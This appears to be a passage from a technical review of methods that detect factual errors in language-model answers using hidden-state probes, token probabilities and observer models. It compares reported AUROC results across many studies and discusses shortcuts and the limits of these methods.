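X is a table with a row for each layer and a column for each feature. U_L combines the rows into a few typical patterns across layers, and U_F does the same for the columns. For the maximum values from Qwen2.5-7B, this shrinks a 9 × 3,584 table to 5 × 64. The method finds U_L and U_F without using labels, by preserving as much of the variation as possible. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then predicts the label from 896 numbers in total.

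The AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 across two models and four datasets. Ordinary principal component analysis with the same number of outputs scored within 0.008 of the new method when all the training data was available. The new method's main benefit is its smaller projection, which needs 1.15 million coefficients instead of 45.6 million. Dividing each answer into consecutive segments, which preserves some of the token order, raised the AUROC by at most 0.004, but the answers had no more than 64 tokens, so there was little order to preserve.

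### Linear probes and supplied answers

Aiersilan tested linear and nonlinear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The models didn't write the answers. They read up to 400 true and false items per dataset, and the probes used the last token's hidden state:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
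| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia facts) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| Synthetic statements | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

The nonlinear probe was never more than 0.01 better than the linear one. A linear probe can perform this well because the transformer has already combined the question and answer, as in the Australian example. On the synthetic statements, however, the linear probes were 91–96% accurate and the nonlinear ones 98–99%. The linear probes ranked the statements almost perfectly, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 suited them less well.

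The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence about real errors. The synthetic set contains 200 true statements drawn from only 78 facts, so the same facts must appear in both training and test data. On HaluEval, Volodichev and colleagues had already reached 0.970 by counting words. TruthfulQA's true and false answers also differ in style. Aiersilan reports results from the best layer for each dataset, which makes them slightly optimistic, but estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the scores by at most 0.02.

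*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on answers that five models wrote themselves. The probes used the last layer's hidden state at the token that ends the answer. The AUROCs of linear and nonlinear probes again differed by no more than 0.01, but they were much lower this time. Averaged over three datasets, the linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.88 for Vicuna-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the model's predictions scored 0.70, higher than both the linear probe and a more elaborate probe that used every layer (0.69).

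| Study | Who wrote the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan, linear probe | Benchmark authors, another model or a template | 0.90–1.00 |
| Suresh and colleagues, linear probe | The probed model | 0.66–0.88 |
| Sharma and colleagues | The probed model | 0.79–0.92 |
| Tong and colleagues | The probed model | 0.76–0.92 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | The probed model | 0.76–0.94 |

These studies use different datasets, labels and detectors, so the table can't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers. But models' own answers are a harder test than the benchmark answers in Aiersilan's study. Correct and incorrect answers from one model are probably more similar in style, though they can still differ in length or hedging.

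### Combining hidden states with likelihood and entropy

HaluNet combines the answer's hidden states with two simpler measures of uncertainty. For each token xₜ, the log-likelihood and the predictive entropy are

ℓₜ = ln p(xₜ) and Hₜ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v the model could have written next. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever word it writes. The log-likelihood is −0.11 if it writes "Canberra" and −2.30 if it writes "Sydney", so only the log-likelihood depends on which word the model writes.

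HaluNet averages each of these measures over the answer. A small convolutional network processes the hidden states from a fixed middle layer, three neighbouring tokens at a time. The detector then learns how to weight the three sources for each answer.

Tong and colleagues tested HaluNet on answers that Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B wrote to questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The model that wrote each answer also labelled it by comparing it with the reference answer. HaluNet's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 when the model received a passage with the question, and from 0.76 to 0.92 when it did not. HaluNet beat the other detectors in most of these tests. On SQuAD questions without their passages, however, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.825 on Qwen3-14B's answers, while HaluNet scored 0.755.

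Labels from the answering model could repeat its mistakes, so three people also judged 300 answers. On the 284 answers left after 16 ambiguous ones were excluded, HaluNet's AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.835 for logistic regression on the same features and 0.737 for entropy alone. Of the fifth of answers with the highest HaluNet risk scores, 96.5% were wrong, compared with 47% of all answers. HaluNet's gain over logistic regression is larger than the gain from Aiersilan's nonlinear probes, perhaps because HaluNet processes a sequence of hidden states instead of a single vector. Randomly flipping 20% of the training labels lowered HaluNet's AUROC by only 0.008 on SQuAD with Llama-3-8B.

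### Before and after the answer

A probe can also use the hidden states of the question alone, before the model has written anything. Such a probe can only forecast an error, because it gives every attempt at the question the same score, even if the model answers "Canberra" on some attempts and "Sydney" on others.

A forecast can achieve a high AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A perfect forecast gives all ten answers to the hard question the same risk, and all ten answers to the easy question a lower one. The ten wrong and ten right answers form 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 81 pairs, the wrong answer is to the hard question and the right one is to the easy question, so the forecast ranks them correctly. Another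 18 pairs are ties between answers to the same question, and each counts as half. The last pair is in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained detectors on the question's hidden states alone and on those of the question and answer together. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o labelled them by comparison with a reference. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the answer:

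| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.821 / 0.890 | 0.799 / 0.838 | 0.712 / 0.779 | 0.808 / 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 / 0.940 | 0.833 / 0.884 | 0.832 / 0.871 | 0.840 / 0.877 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.839 / 0.888 | 0.830 / 0.857 | 0.747 / 0.755 | 0.796 / 0.825 |

Adding the answer to the question raised the AUROC in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.04. Most of the ranking performance therefore came from the question, presumably because the models tend to fail on recognisable kinds of question. In a separate test on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.822 with the first 5% of the answer's tokens to 0.871 with all of them. These figures don't match the main results, where the question alone scored 0.873, so only the upward trend is informative. HaluNet got most of its signal from the start of the answer. On SQuAD without passages,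 it scored 0.804 with only the first three tokens and 0.827 with the complete answer.

The average gain of 0.04 may understate what the answer adds, because pooled AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. Sharma and colleagues also calculated AUROC within each question, where a forecast based only on the question would score exactly 0.5. Their detector reached 0.81 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA, so the answer's hidden states help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Part of this separation could come from wording, such as a hedge or an unusually long explanation, rather than from a representation of correctness.

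HalluTracer always uses the last token of the prompt, but that token comes before the answer on only one of its four benchmarks, TruthfulQA. There, it predicted whether the model's upcoming answer would contain a factual error, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81 for six models. On the other three benchmarks, the statement to judge was already in the prompt, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Those higher results come from reading a finished statement, much as SAPLMA did, and don't show that a probe can predict errors that well in advance. SAPLMA had failed on one of the benchmarks, HELM, but HalluTracer's probes, which were trained on HELM itself, scored 0.88 to 0.90. SAPLMA therefore probably failed because it didn't transfer well from its own training statements.

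The models in the TruthfulQA test always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt determined each answer. In principle, a detector could have worked out the answer in advance and checked it. But a detector that reads the hidden state at the last prompt token works only if that state already contains the relevant information, and the later words of the answer may depend on computation the model has not yet done.

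A forecast is useful because it comes early enough to act on. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose sending risky questions to a stronger model or a search system before the first model finishes answering. Their preprint has only a placeholder, "xxx", for the resulting improvement in accuracy.

### Larger models and longer answers

There is little evidence on larger models. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that AUROC hardly changed with size. A second measure, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, rose by up to 12.7 points. It averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as a detector rejects more of them. They interpret the increase as better ranking by the larger models' detectors, but it doesn't show that detection improved, because even random rejection would score higher on a more accurate model.

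Guo and colleagues' forecasts on TruthfulQA improved with size across the same three models, from 0.754 to 0.797 and 0.810. But their forecasts for Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.734, lower than for the smallest Qwen model, so size doesn't explain the results across model families. The only larger model in any of these studies is Falcon-40B, from 2023. On Falcon-40B's sentences, MIND's correlation with human labels was 0.50, near the top of the range for the six models. These studies therefore don't show whether the signal is as strong in the far more capable models of 2026, many of which outside researchers can't probe.

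Long answers have received even less attention. HaluNet uses at most 50 tokens, and the HELM passages average about three sentences. Suresh and colleagues included StrategyQA, in which models reason step by step before answering, but their main results are averages over it and two sets of short factual questions. A chain of reasoning can contain a false step and still end in the right answer, or follow correct steps to a wrong conclusion. A single label for the whole answer doesn't distinguish these cases, and the last token's hidden state may reflect the conclusion more than the step where the reasoning failed.

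## What hidden states add to the visible text and probabilities

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 may still add little if the words of the answer and the probabilities of its tokens already give much the same ranking. Its standalone score does not measure how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. Most studies of probes report only the standalone score.

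Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measure the improvement as

Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

Here S is the information available without hidden states, and H is the hidden states. A gain (Δ) of 0.03 means that, out of every 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the detector with hidden states ranks about three more correctly than the detector without them. If a probe has only learned to recognise long answers, and S already includes length, Δ will be about zero however well the probe does alone. Some overlap between S and H is inevitable, because a language model computes its token probabilities from its last layer's hidden states.

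### A baseline with five blocks

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the identifier task, the models read about an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its code in a public catalogue. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that does not exist, so a real code for the wrong technique passed. About 8% of Qwen's answers and 4% of Llama's were wrong. In the other task, both models answered 18% to 19% of multiple-choice questions incorrectly.

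The baseline S combines five blocks of information:

| Block | Identifier task | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The codes given | The letter chosen |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number of codes | Lengths of the options, shared words |
| Text | The full answer | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation | Token probabilities, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement between samples |
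| Prompt | The prompt and type of task | The question and all the options |

Some blocks contain only a few numbers and others thousands of word features, so the researchers used stacking. A separate logistic regression turns each block into one score, and a final logistic regression combines the five scores. The version with hidden states adds a sixth score from a linear probe on a layer about 70% of the way through the model. The final regression trains on scores for answers that the block classifiers did not train on. Otherwise it would give too much weight to whichever block classifier had memorised its training data best.

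Each prompt in the identifier task had six answers, and all six went into the same set, either training or test. This prevents the leak that Sharma and colleagues found when they split answers at random.

| Model and task | S | H alone | S + H | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006–0.0028) |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014–0.0075) |
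| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189–0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447–0.0751) |

Hidden states improved the detector in all four cases. They added almost nothing on identifiers, even though the probes alone scored above 0.91 there, and considerably more on multiple choice, where the probes alone scored about 0.8. The gain for Qwen on multiple choice is slightly overstated because it is measured against all five blocks together, and the generation block alone scored a little higher, at 0.8256. Compared with that block, the full detector gained 0.023.

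### Why a small gain can hide a strong signal

A detector using only the codes in Qwen's answers reached an AUROC of 0.9826. Using all five blocks raised this to 0.9889, leaving at most 0.0111 to gain. On the identifier task, hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for both models. On multiple choice, they closed 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. The two tasks differ much less by this measure than in raw gains.

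The codes are so informative because the same ones recur. Splitting by prompt keeps the six answers to one prompt together, but a made-up code can appear in answers to several prompts, so a classifier can memorise that the code is fake. Li and colleagues planned to test on codes absent from the training data but could not, because shared prompts and codes linked 99% of the data into one group. They did redefine the task so that each test set covered a different block of codes. The baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285, close to Qwen's gain on multiple choice. The labels also changed, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the original baseline having left little room for improvement.

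In another experiment, the probe used hidden states from Qwen reading a sentence that said the code exists in the catalogue, instead of those from its original answer. The AUROC of the hidden states alone rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. The hidden states evidently contained plenty of information about errors, but the baseline already had most of it. The gain also depends on the type of probe. On multiple choice, replacing Qwen's linear probe with a neural network cut the gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero.

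A weak baseline can inflate the gain from hidden states. Removing the generation block raised Qwen's gain on multiple choice from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the score of the detector with hidden states fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251. Llama usually explained its choice at length, while Qwen typically gave just a letter. Adding Llama's full response to the text block raised the baseline to 0.7689 and lowered the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (0.0264–0.0515). The text blocks count words and short strings of characters, so a baseline that processed the explanations with a language model might reduce the gain further.

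### Comparing probes with the model's own probabilities

A model's probabilities can reveal an error even when its answer doesn't. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 models 1,200 logical conclusions to check. Half followed from the premises, and each of the others contained one edit that made it invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time, so its answers contained no information about validity. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument not in its training data.

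But the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" contained most of the same information. The "yes" score minus the "no" score, called the margin, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The margin was positive for every conclusion, which is why the model always answered "yes", but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Raising the threshold for answering "yes" from zero to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

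The probe beat the margin by 0.076 for this model, 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter model. These differences compare two separate detectors, so they don't measure Δ, and combining the two might work better than using either alone. But they show that a high probe score, even when the answer is wrong, is weak evidence of knowledge that appears only in the hidden states.

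Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a detector using ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness, scored 0.947 under strict labels, while a hidden-state probe scored 0.818. Combining the two did not improve on the visible features alone. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. Fluent errors by stronger models would be harder to detect from visible features.

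### Question-side shortcuts

A probe can also score well by detecting the kind of question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about chemistry and 100 about medieval battles, and gets 80 of the chemistry questions right but only 20 of the battle questions. A probe that detects only the topic gives every battle question the same high risk and every chemistry question the same low one. Of the 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it ranks 6,400 correctly, ties on 3,200 and ranks 400 incorrectly. Its AUROC is 0.80, but on the battle questions alone it would be 0.5, because the probe can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a topic.

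Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found shortcuts of this kind in several popular datasets. Some topics had far higher error rates than others. The form of the question also mattered, since a model can guess half of two-option questions correctly but almost no open-ended ones. Incomplete reference answers create another shortcut. If the reference lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

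To estimate the total effect, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, using only the question's Sentence-BERT embedding. Sentence-BERT has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. The classifier's score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Across six datasets, the AQE ranged from an AUROC of 0.667 to 0.826, so a detector could do fairly well without any information about Llama's internal state.

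Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts. For ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, and Explain, which has long-form answers, they trained and tested on different topics. For HotpotQA, they removed questions with two options, and for Mintaka, they made both changes. The table gives AUROCs before and after these changes. "Confidence" uses the probabilities of the most likely first tokens when Llama is prompted to answer in one word.

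| Dataset | Question only (AQE) | Hidden states | Confidence | Confidence and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 / 0.576 | 0.888 / 0.703 | 0.692 / 0.731 | 0.890 / 0.761 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 / 0.616 | 0.771 / 0.728 | 0.721 / 0.755 | 0.794 / 0.749 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 / 0.554 | 0.806 / 0.732 | 0.777 / 0.738 | 0.834 / 0.755 |
| Explain | 0.694 / 0.619 | 0.847 / 0.686 | 0.629 / 0.623 | 0.854 / 0.700 |

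The hidden-state probe got worse on every dataset once the shortcuts were gone. On ParaRel, its AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.703, and confidence alone then did better than the probe.

The researchers subtract the AQE from the probe's AUROC and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. On the original ParaRel, this leaves only 0.062. After the changes, the remainder grew to about 0.13 on ParaRel and from 0.12 to 0.18 on HotpotQA, but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain. For the original Mintaka the paper gives 0.085, but its own AUROCs give 0.104, so the remainder there hardly changed. (The paper also gives two AQE values for the original HotpotQA, 0.684 and 0.701.)

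The subtraction is only a rough guide, because AUROCs aren't additive. Useless information scores 0.5 rather than 0, and a high AQE leaves little room for a remainder, as the codes did in the identifier task. Sentence-BERT may also miss features of the question that a larger model would detect, such as how obscure a person is, and the subtraction would count these as self-awareness.

The last two columns of the table show how much hidden states add to confidence. After the changes, the gain fell from about 0.20 on the original dataset to 0.03 for ParaRel, from about 0.07 to slightly below zero for Mintaka, from about 0.06 to 0.02 for HotpotQA, and from about 0.23 to 0.08 for Explain. Much of the original gain therefore came from recognising familiar topics and types of question, which a detector could do from the question's text.

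### Probing a model that did not write the answer

Sentence-BERT encodes few facts, and its input does not include the answer. A second language model that processes the whole text, called an observer model, is a much stronger test of what a detector can learn without the generating model's hidden states.

In *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025), the observer model Gemma-2-9B processed a news article followed by a sentence about it. A linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop predicted whether the article supported the sentence. The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. It scored 0.75 on ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one (for example, a bald character goes for a haircut), compared with 0.66 for a measure of word overlap. Language models wrote the false sentences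 on request, so the news result probably overstates how well the probe would detect ordinary errors. In a test on a million unrelated passages, repetitive text received the lowest risk scores, so the probe may partly measure whether a sentence repeats what came before.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) used ordinary model outputs from RAGTruth. Four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters processed the source, question and response. A linear probe on the response tokens' average hidden state in a middle layer reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. The same probe worked on responses from all six generating models, including GPT-4 (AUROC 0.811), whose hidden states outside researchers can't obtain. Leaving a generating model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

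Adding the best observer's score to LettuceDetect, the text-based detector described earlier, raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924. This gain of 0.060 (0.050–0.070) is about as large as the largest gain that Li and colleagues found over the full five-block baseline, but it can't come from information beyond the text, because anyone can compute an observer's hidden states from the text. The probe extracted more information from the text than LettuceDetect did. It also did better than asking the observers directly whether the source supported the response, which gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. However, the researchers tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the difference.

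### Checking the source or knowing the facts

These results show that a detector can work well even if the generating model has no private information about its own mistakes. However, the observers arguably had an easier task, because both studies included the source in the input. An observer could detect a wrong dose just by comparing the response with the source, without any prior information about the drug. The generating model could still have its own signal of the mistake, which these tests would not reveal.

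Without a source, an observer has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters write long factual answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to label names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or not. For each model, the researchers built a detector by training a probe and slightly adjusting the model's layers, using that model's own answers. When they applied the detector to the other models' answers, its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers.

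Larger detectors did better on every model's answers, and every detector did better on answers from smaller models. This fits the explanation that observers succeed because they have relevant knowledge. A 70-billion-parameter model is more likely to have learned which court cases exist, so its hidden states may differ when it reads a case that a smaller model invented. But the larger detectors also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of their advantage, as Obeso and colleagues note.

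*External Observers May See More Clearly* tested an observer smaller than the generating model. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, processed answers by Mistral-7B, and classifiers used the hidden states to detect the tokens where hallucinations began. The best classifier on SmolLM2's states had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best on Mistral's own states and 0.005 for random guessing. The observer's size can't explain this result, but the evidence is thin. The test contained only 57 tokens where hallucinations began, and the researchers ran it once. With the simplest classifier, Mistral's own states did better, at 0.172 against 0.130. The questions also came from RAGTruth, which provides a source with each question, so detecting these errors may not have required much world knowledge.

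### Is any of the signal private?

Even if an observer succeeds, the generating model's own hidden states may contain additional information. One could test this by adding those states to a detector that already uses an observer and measuring the gain. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on a generating model's own states, and the five-block baseline included no observer.

In the closest test, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly. The probes used hidden states from the question alone, before any answer, taken either from the model itself or from another model. On full test sets, a model's own states gave no general advantage. Gemma's own states predicted its correctness slightly better than other models' states did on factual questions, but they were also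 usually the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, which suggests that they represent questions better in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a model's hidden states carry information about its own correctness that other models' states lack, and that agreement between models was masking this. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Llama's states can predict Qwen's success fairly well by predicting Llama's. When the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states predicted its success on factual questions better than other models' states did. The advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers, even when the other models included one with 32 billion parameters. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as one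 would expect if it came from retrieving particular facts. There was no consistent advantage on mathematics questions.

This is the best evidence here that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but the test probably exaggerates how useful that information is. On these questions, Qwen is wrong whenever Llama is right, so any signal in Llama's states that Llama will succeed pushes the outside probe towards the wrong prediction for Qwen. This increases the advantage of Qwen's own states. On the full test sets, where the same signal helps the outside probe, the advantage mostly disappeared. The probes also used only the question, so they could not detect anything that arises during writing, such as a close choice between two names. Token probabilities would also reveal some of that.

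## Recall of learned associations and its difference from truth

The tests by Ashuach and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain signs of a model retrieving particular facts. But a model can retrieve a strong association that is wrong for the question. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling learned information about the subject rather than whether its answer is true.

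The paper's example is Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. A model may therefore complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The paper counts the first answer as correct and the second as false, since he was born in Honolulu. (Obama taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere, so the example works better with "taught".) If the same association produces both a true answer and a false one, the hidden states behind them may be hard to tell apart. By contrast, the model has learned little about Brenda Johnston. If it gives her birthplace as "Portland", the answer is a guess that depends little on her name, and a probe may be able to detect this.

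### Three steps of factual recall

The argument builds on an account of recall that Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the hidden states of the subject's tokens take on information about the subject. For "Barack Obama", this could include both Honolulu and Chicago.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
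3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute it will give as the answer.

The same process can produce a false answer if the model extracts "Chicago" when the correct answer is "Honolulu". When the model guesses about Brenda Johnston, it has little to extract because the early layers add little information to her name.

### Sorting answers by blocking attention

To test this, Cheang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 prompts about people in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The prompts asked only for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Chicago example illustrates the hypothesis but isn't from the data.

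For each false answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If P is the distribution before blocking and Q the one after, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/M(v))

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If blocking "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.19. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is less than 0.01.

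The threshold is the average divergence over all correct answers. A false answer with a divergence above this threshold is an associated hallucination, and any other false answer is an unassociated hallucination. Correct answers count as factual associations whatever their divergence.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual associations | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
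| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six of Llama's false answers was an associated hallucination, and about one in seven of Mistral's.

### Detection and refusal

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well common signals separate each type of hallucination from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROCs for Llama were:

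| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the last token. Checking whether several sampled answers agree didn't solve the problem either, with Llama scoring 0.62 on associated hallucinations and 0.84 on unassociated ones. Such checks also fail on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors.

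A single AUROC can obscure poor detection of associated hallucinations. If a detector scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on unassociated ones, its AUROC on Llama's natural mixture of the two would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89.

The same difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led it to hallucinate and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had answered correctly. The version trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new questions of the type it was trained on, while the version trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new questions of its type. The first version also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those the model had originally answered correctly. It had evidently learned to recognise unfamiliar subjects, which did not help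 it distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers.

### Popular subjects

Cheang and colleagues used monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page to estimate how often the person appears in training data. For the least-viewed people, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most-viewed people, 52% were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations.

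Popularity therefore helps predict unassociated hallucinations, much like the question-side shortcuts described earlier, but not associated ones. People probably ask more about famous subjects than obscure ones, so associated hallucinations may be more common in everyday use than in this dataset. However, even for the most-viewed people, associated hallucinations made up only 14 of every 48 false answers.

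*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, found that the models recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it. A probe for familiarity would therefore rate answers about the entity as safe while the model still lacks those facts.

### What the definition builds in

Attention from the subject matters more for associated hallucinations than for unassociated ones, but this is expected because Cheang and colleagues sorted hallucinations by the effect of blocking attention. They acknowledge this and point to measurements they did not use for the sorting. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token changed the output in similar ways for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and less for unassociated ones. The subject's hidden states were also about equally large for correct answers and associated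 hallucinations, but about 5% smaller for unassociated ones in Llama's middle layers.

The last token's hidden states show the same grouping. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity within a group had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. The silhouette coefficient is near 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are fully separate. It was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated ones.

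These results support the recall account, but they don't show that the false answers came from names that appear together in training text. Blocking attention to the subject's name measures how much an answer depends on that name, but a model can use a name without having learned anything about the person. If asked for the father of an obscure Giovanni Rossi, it may guess an Italian name from the spelling alone. Blocking attention to "Giovanni Rossi" would change that guess a lot, so the guess could count as an associated hallucination.

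The threshold also makes the AUROC of 0.69 hard to interpret. Associated hallucinations all have above-average divergence, while correct answers can be above or below average. Suppose half of the correct answers are below average and the other half have the same spread of divergences as the associated hallucinations. A probe that measured only divergence would then reach an AUROC of 0.75 without any information about truth. The 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contain a separate signal of truth. Comparing true and false answers with the same divergence would be a better test.

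The experiments cover only two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four kinds of short factual prompt. The last-token probe used the last layer, although most studies find a stronger signal in the middle layers. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes two signals, one that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and one contained in the generated answer itself. The cosine similarities come from the last token of the prompt, before the answer exists, so they can't reflect the second signal.

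### Association errors found without blocking attention

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied similar errors without using attention to define them. Each of their 2,925 questions describes two similar scientists and adds one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model may still answer "Einstein" because he is strongly associated with relativity. The researchers also tested whether the model could answer a separate question about the deciding fact for each scientist.

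Models from four companies made errors on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In 36% to 80% of these errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the error rate was at most 3.4%.

Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which was the case in 61% of questions, so fame did not explain the errors. The misleading association seems to be with a particular award, employer or field. Fame may give a model more associations to confuse without determining which one it uses.

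On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, three hidden-state detectors had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, or 0.57 to 0.73 when the model could answer both separate questions. These results support Cheang and colleagues' warning about detectors without relying on their definition. A detector that compared the answer with the scientists' profiles had an AUROC of 0.987.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) shows that changing the prompt can reveal these errors better than probing the hidden states. In one example, the model must choose whether a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records, but not with the act All-Stars, is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The correct answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The method measures how much each keyword affects the model's preference between the two names, then removes an influential keyword and measures the effects of the others again. If "Warner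 Bros. Records" caused the error, then without it "All-Stars" should determine the answer, and the model should switch to Stewart. If the model had answered "Stewart" because of "All-Stars", removing that keyword should leave it with no clear preference.

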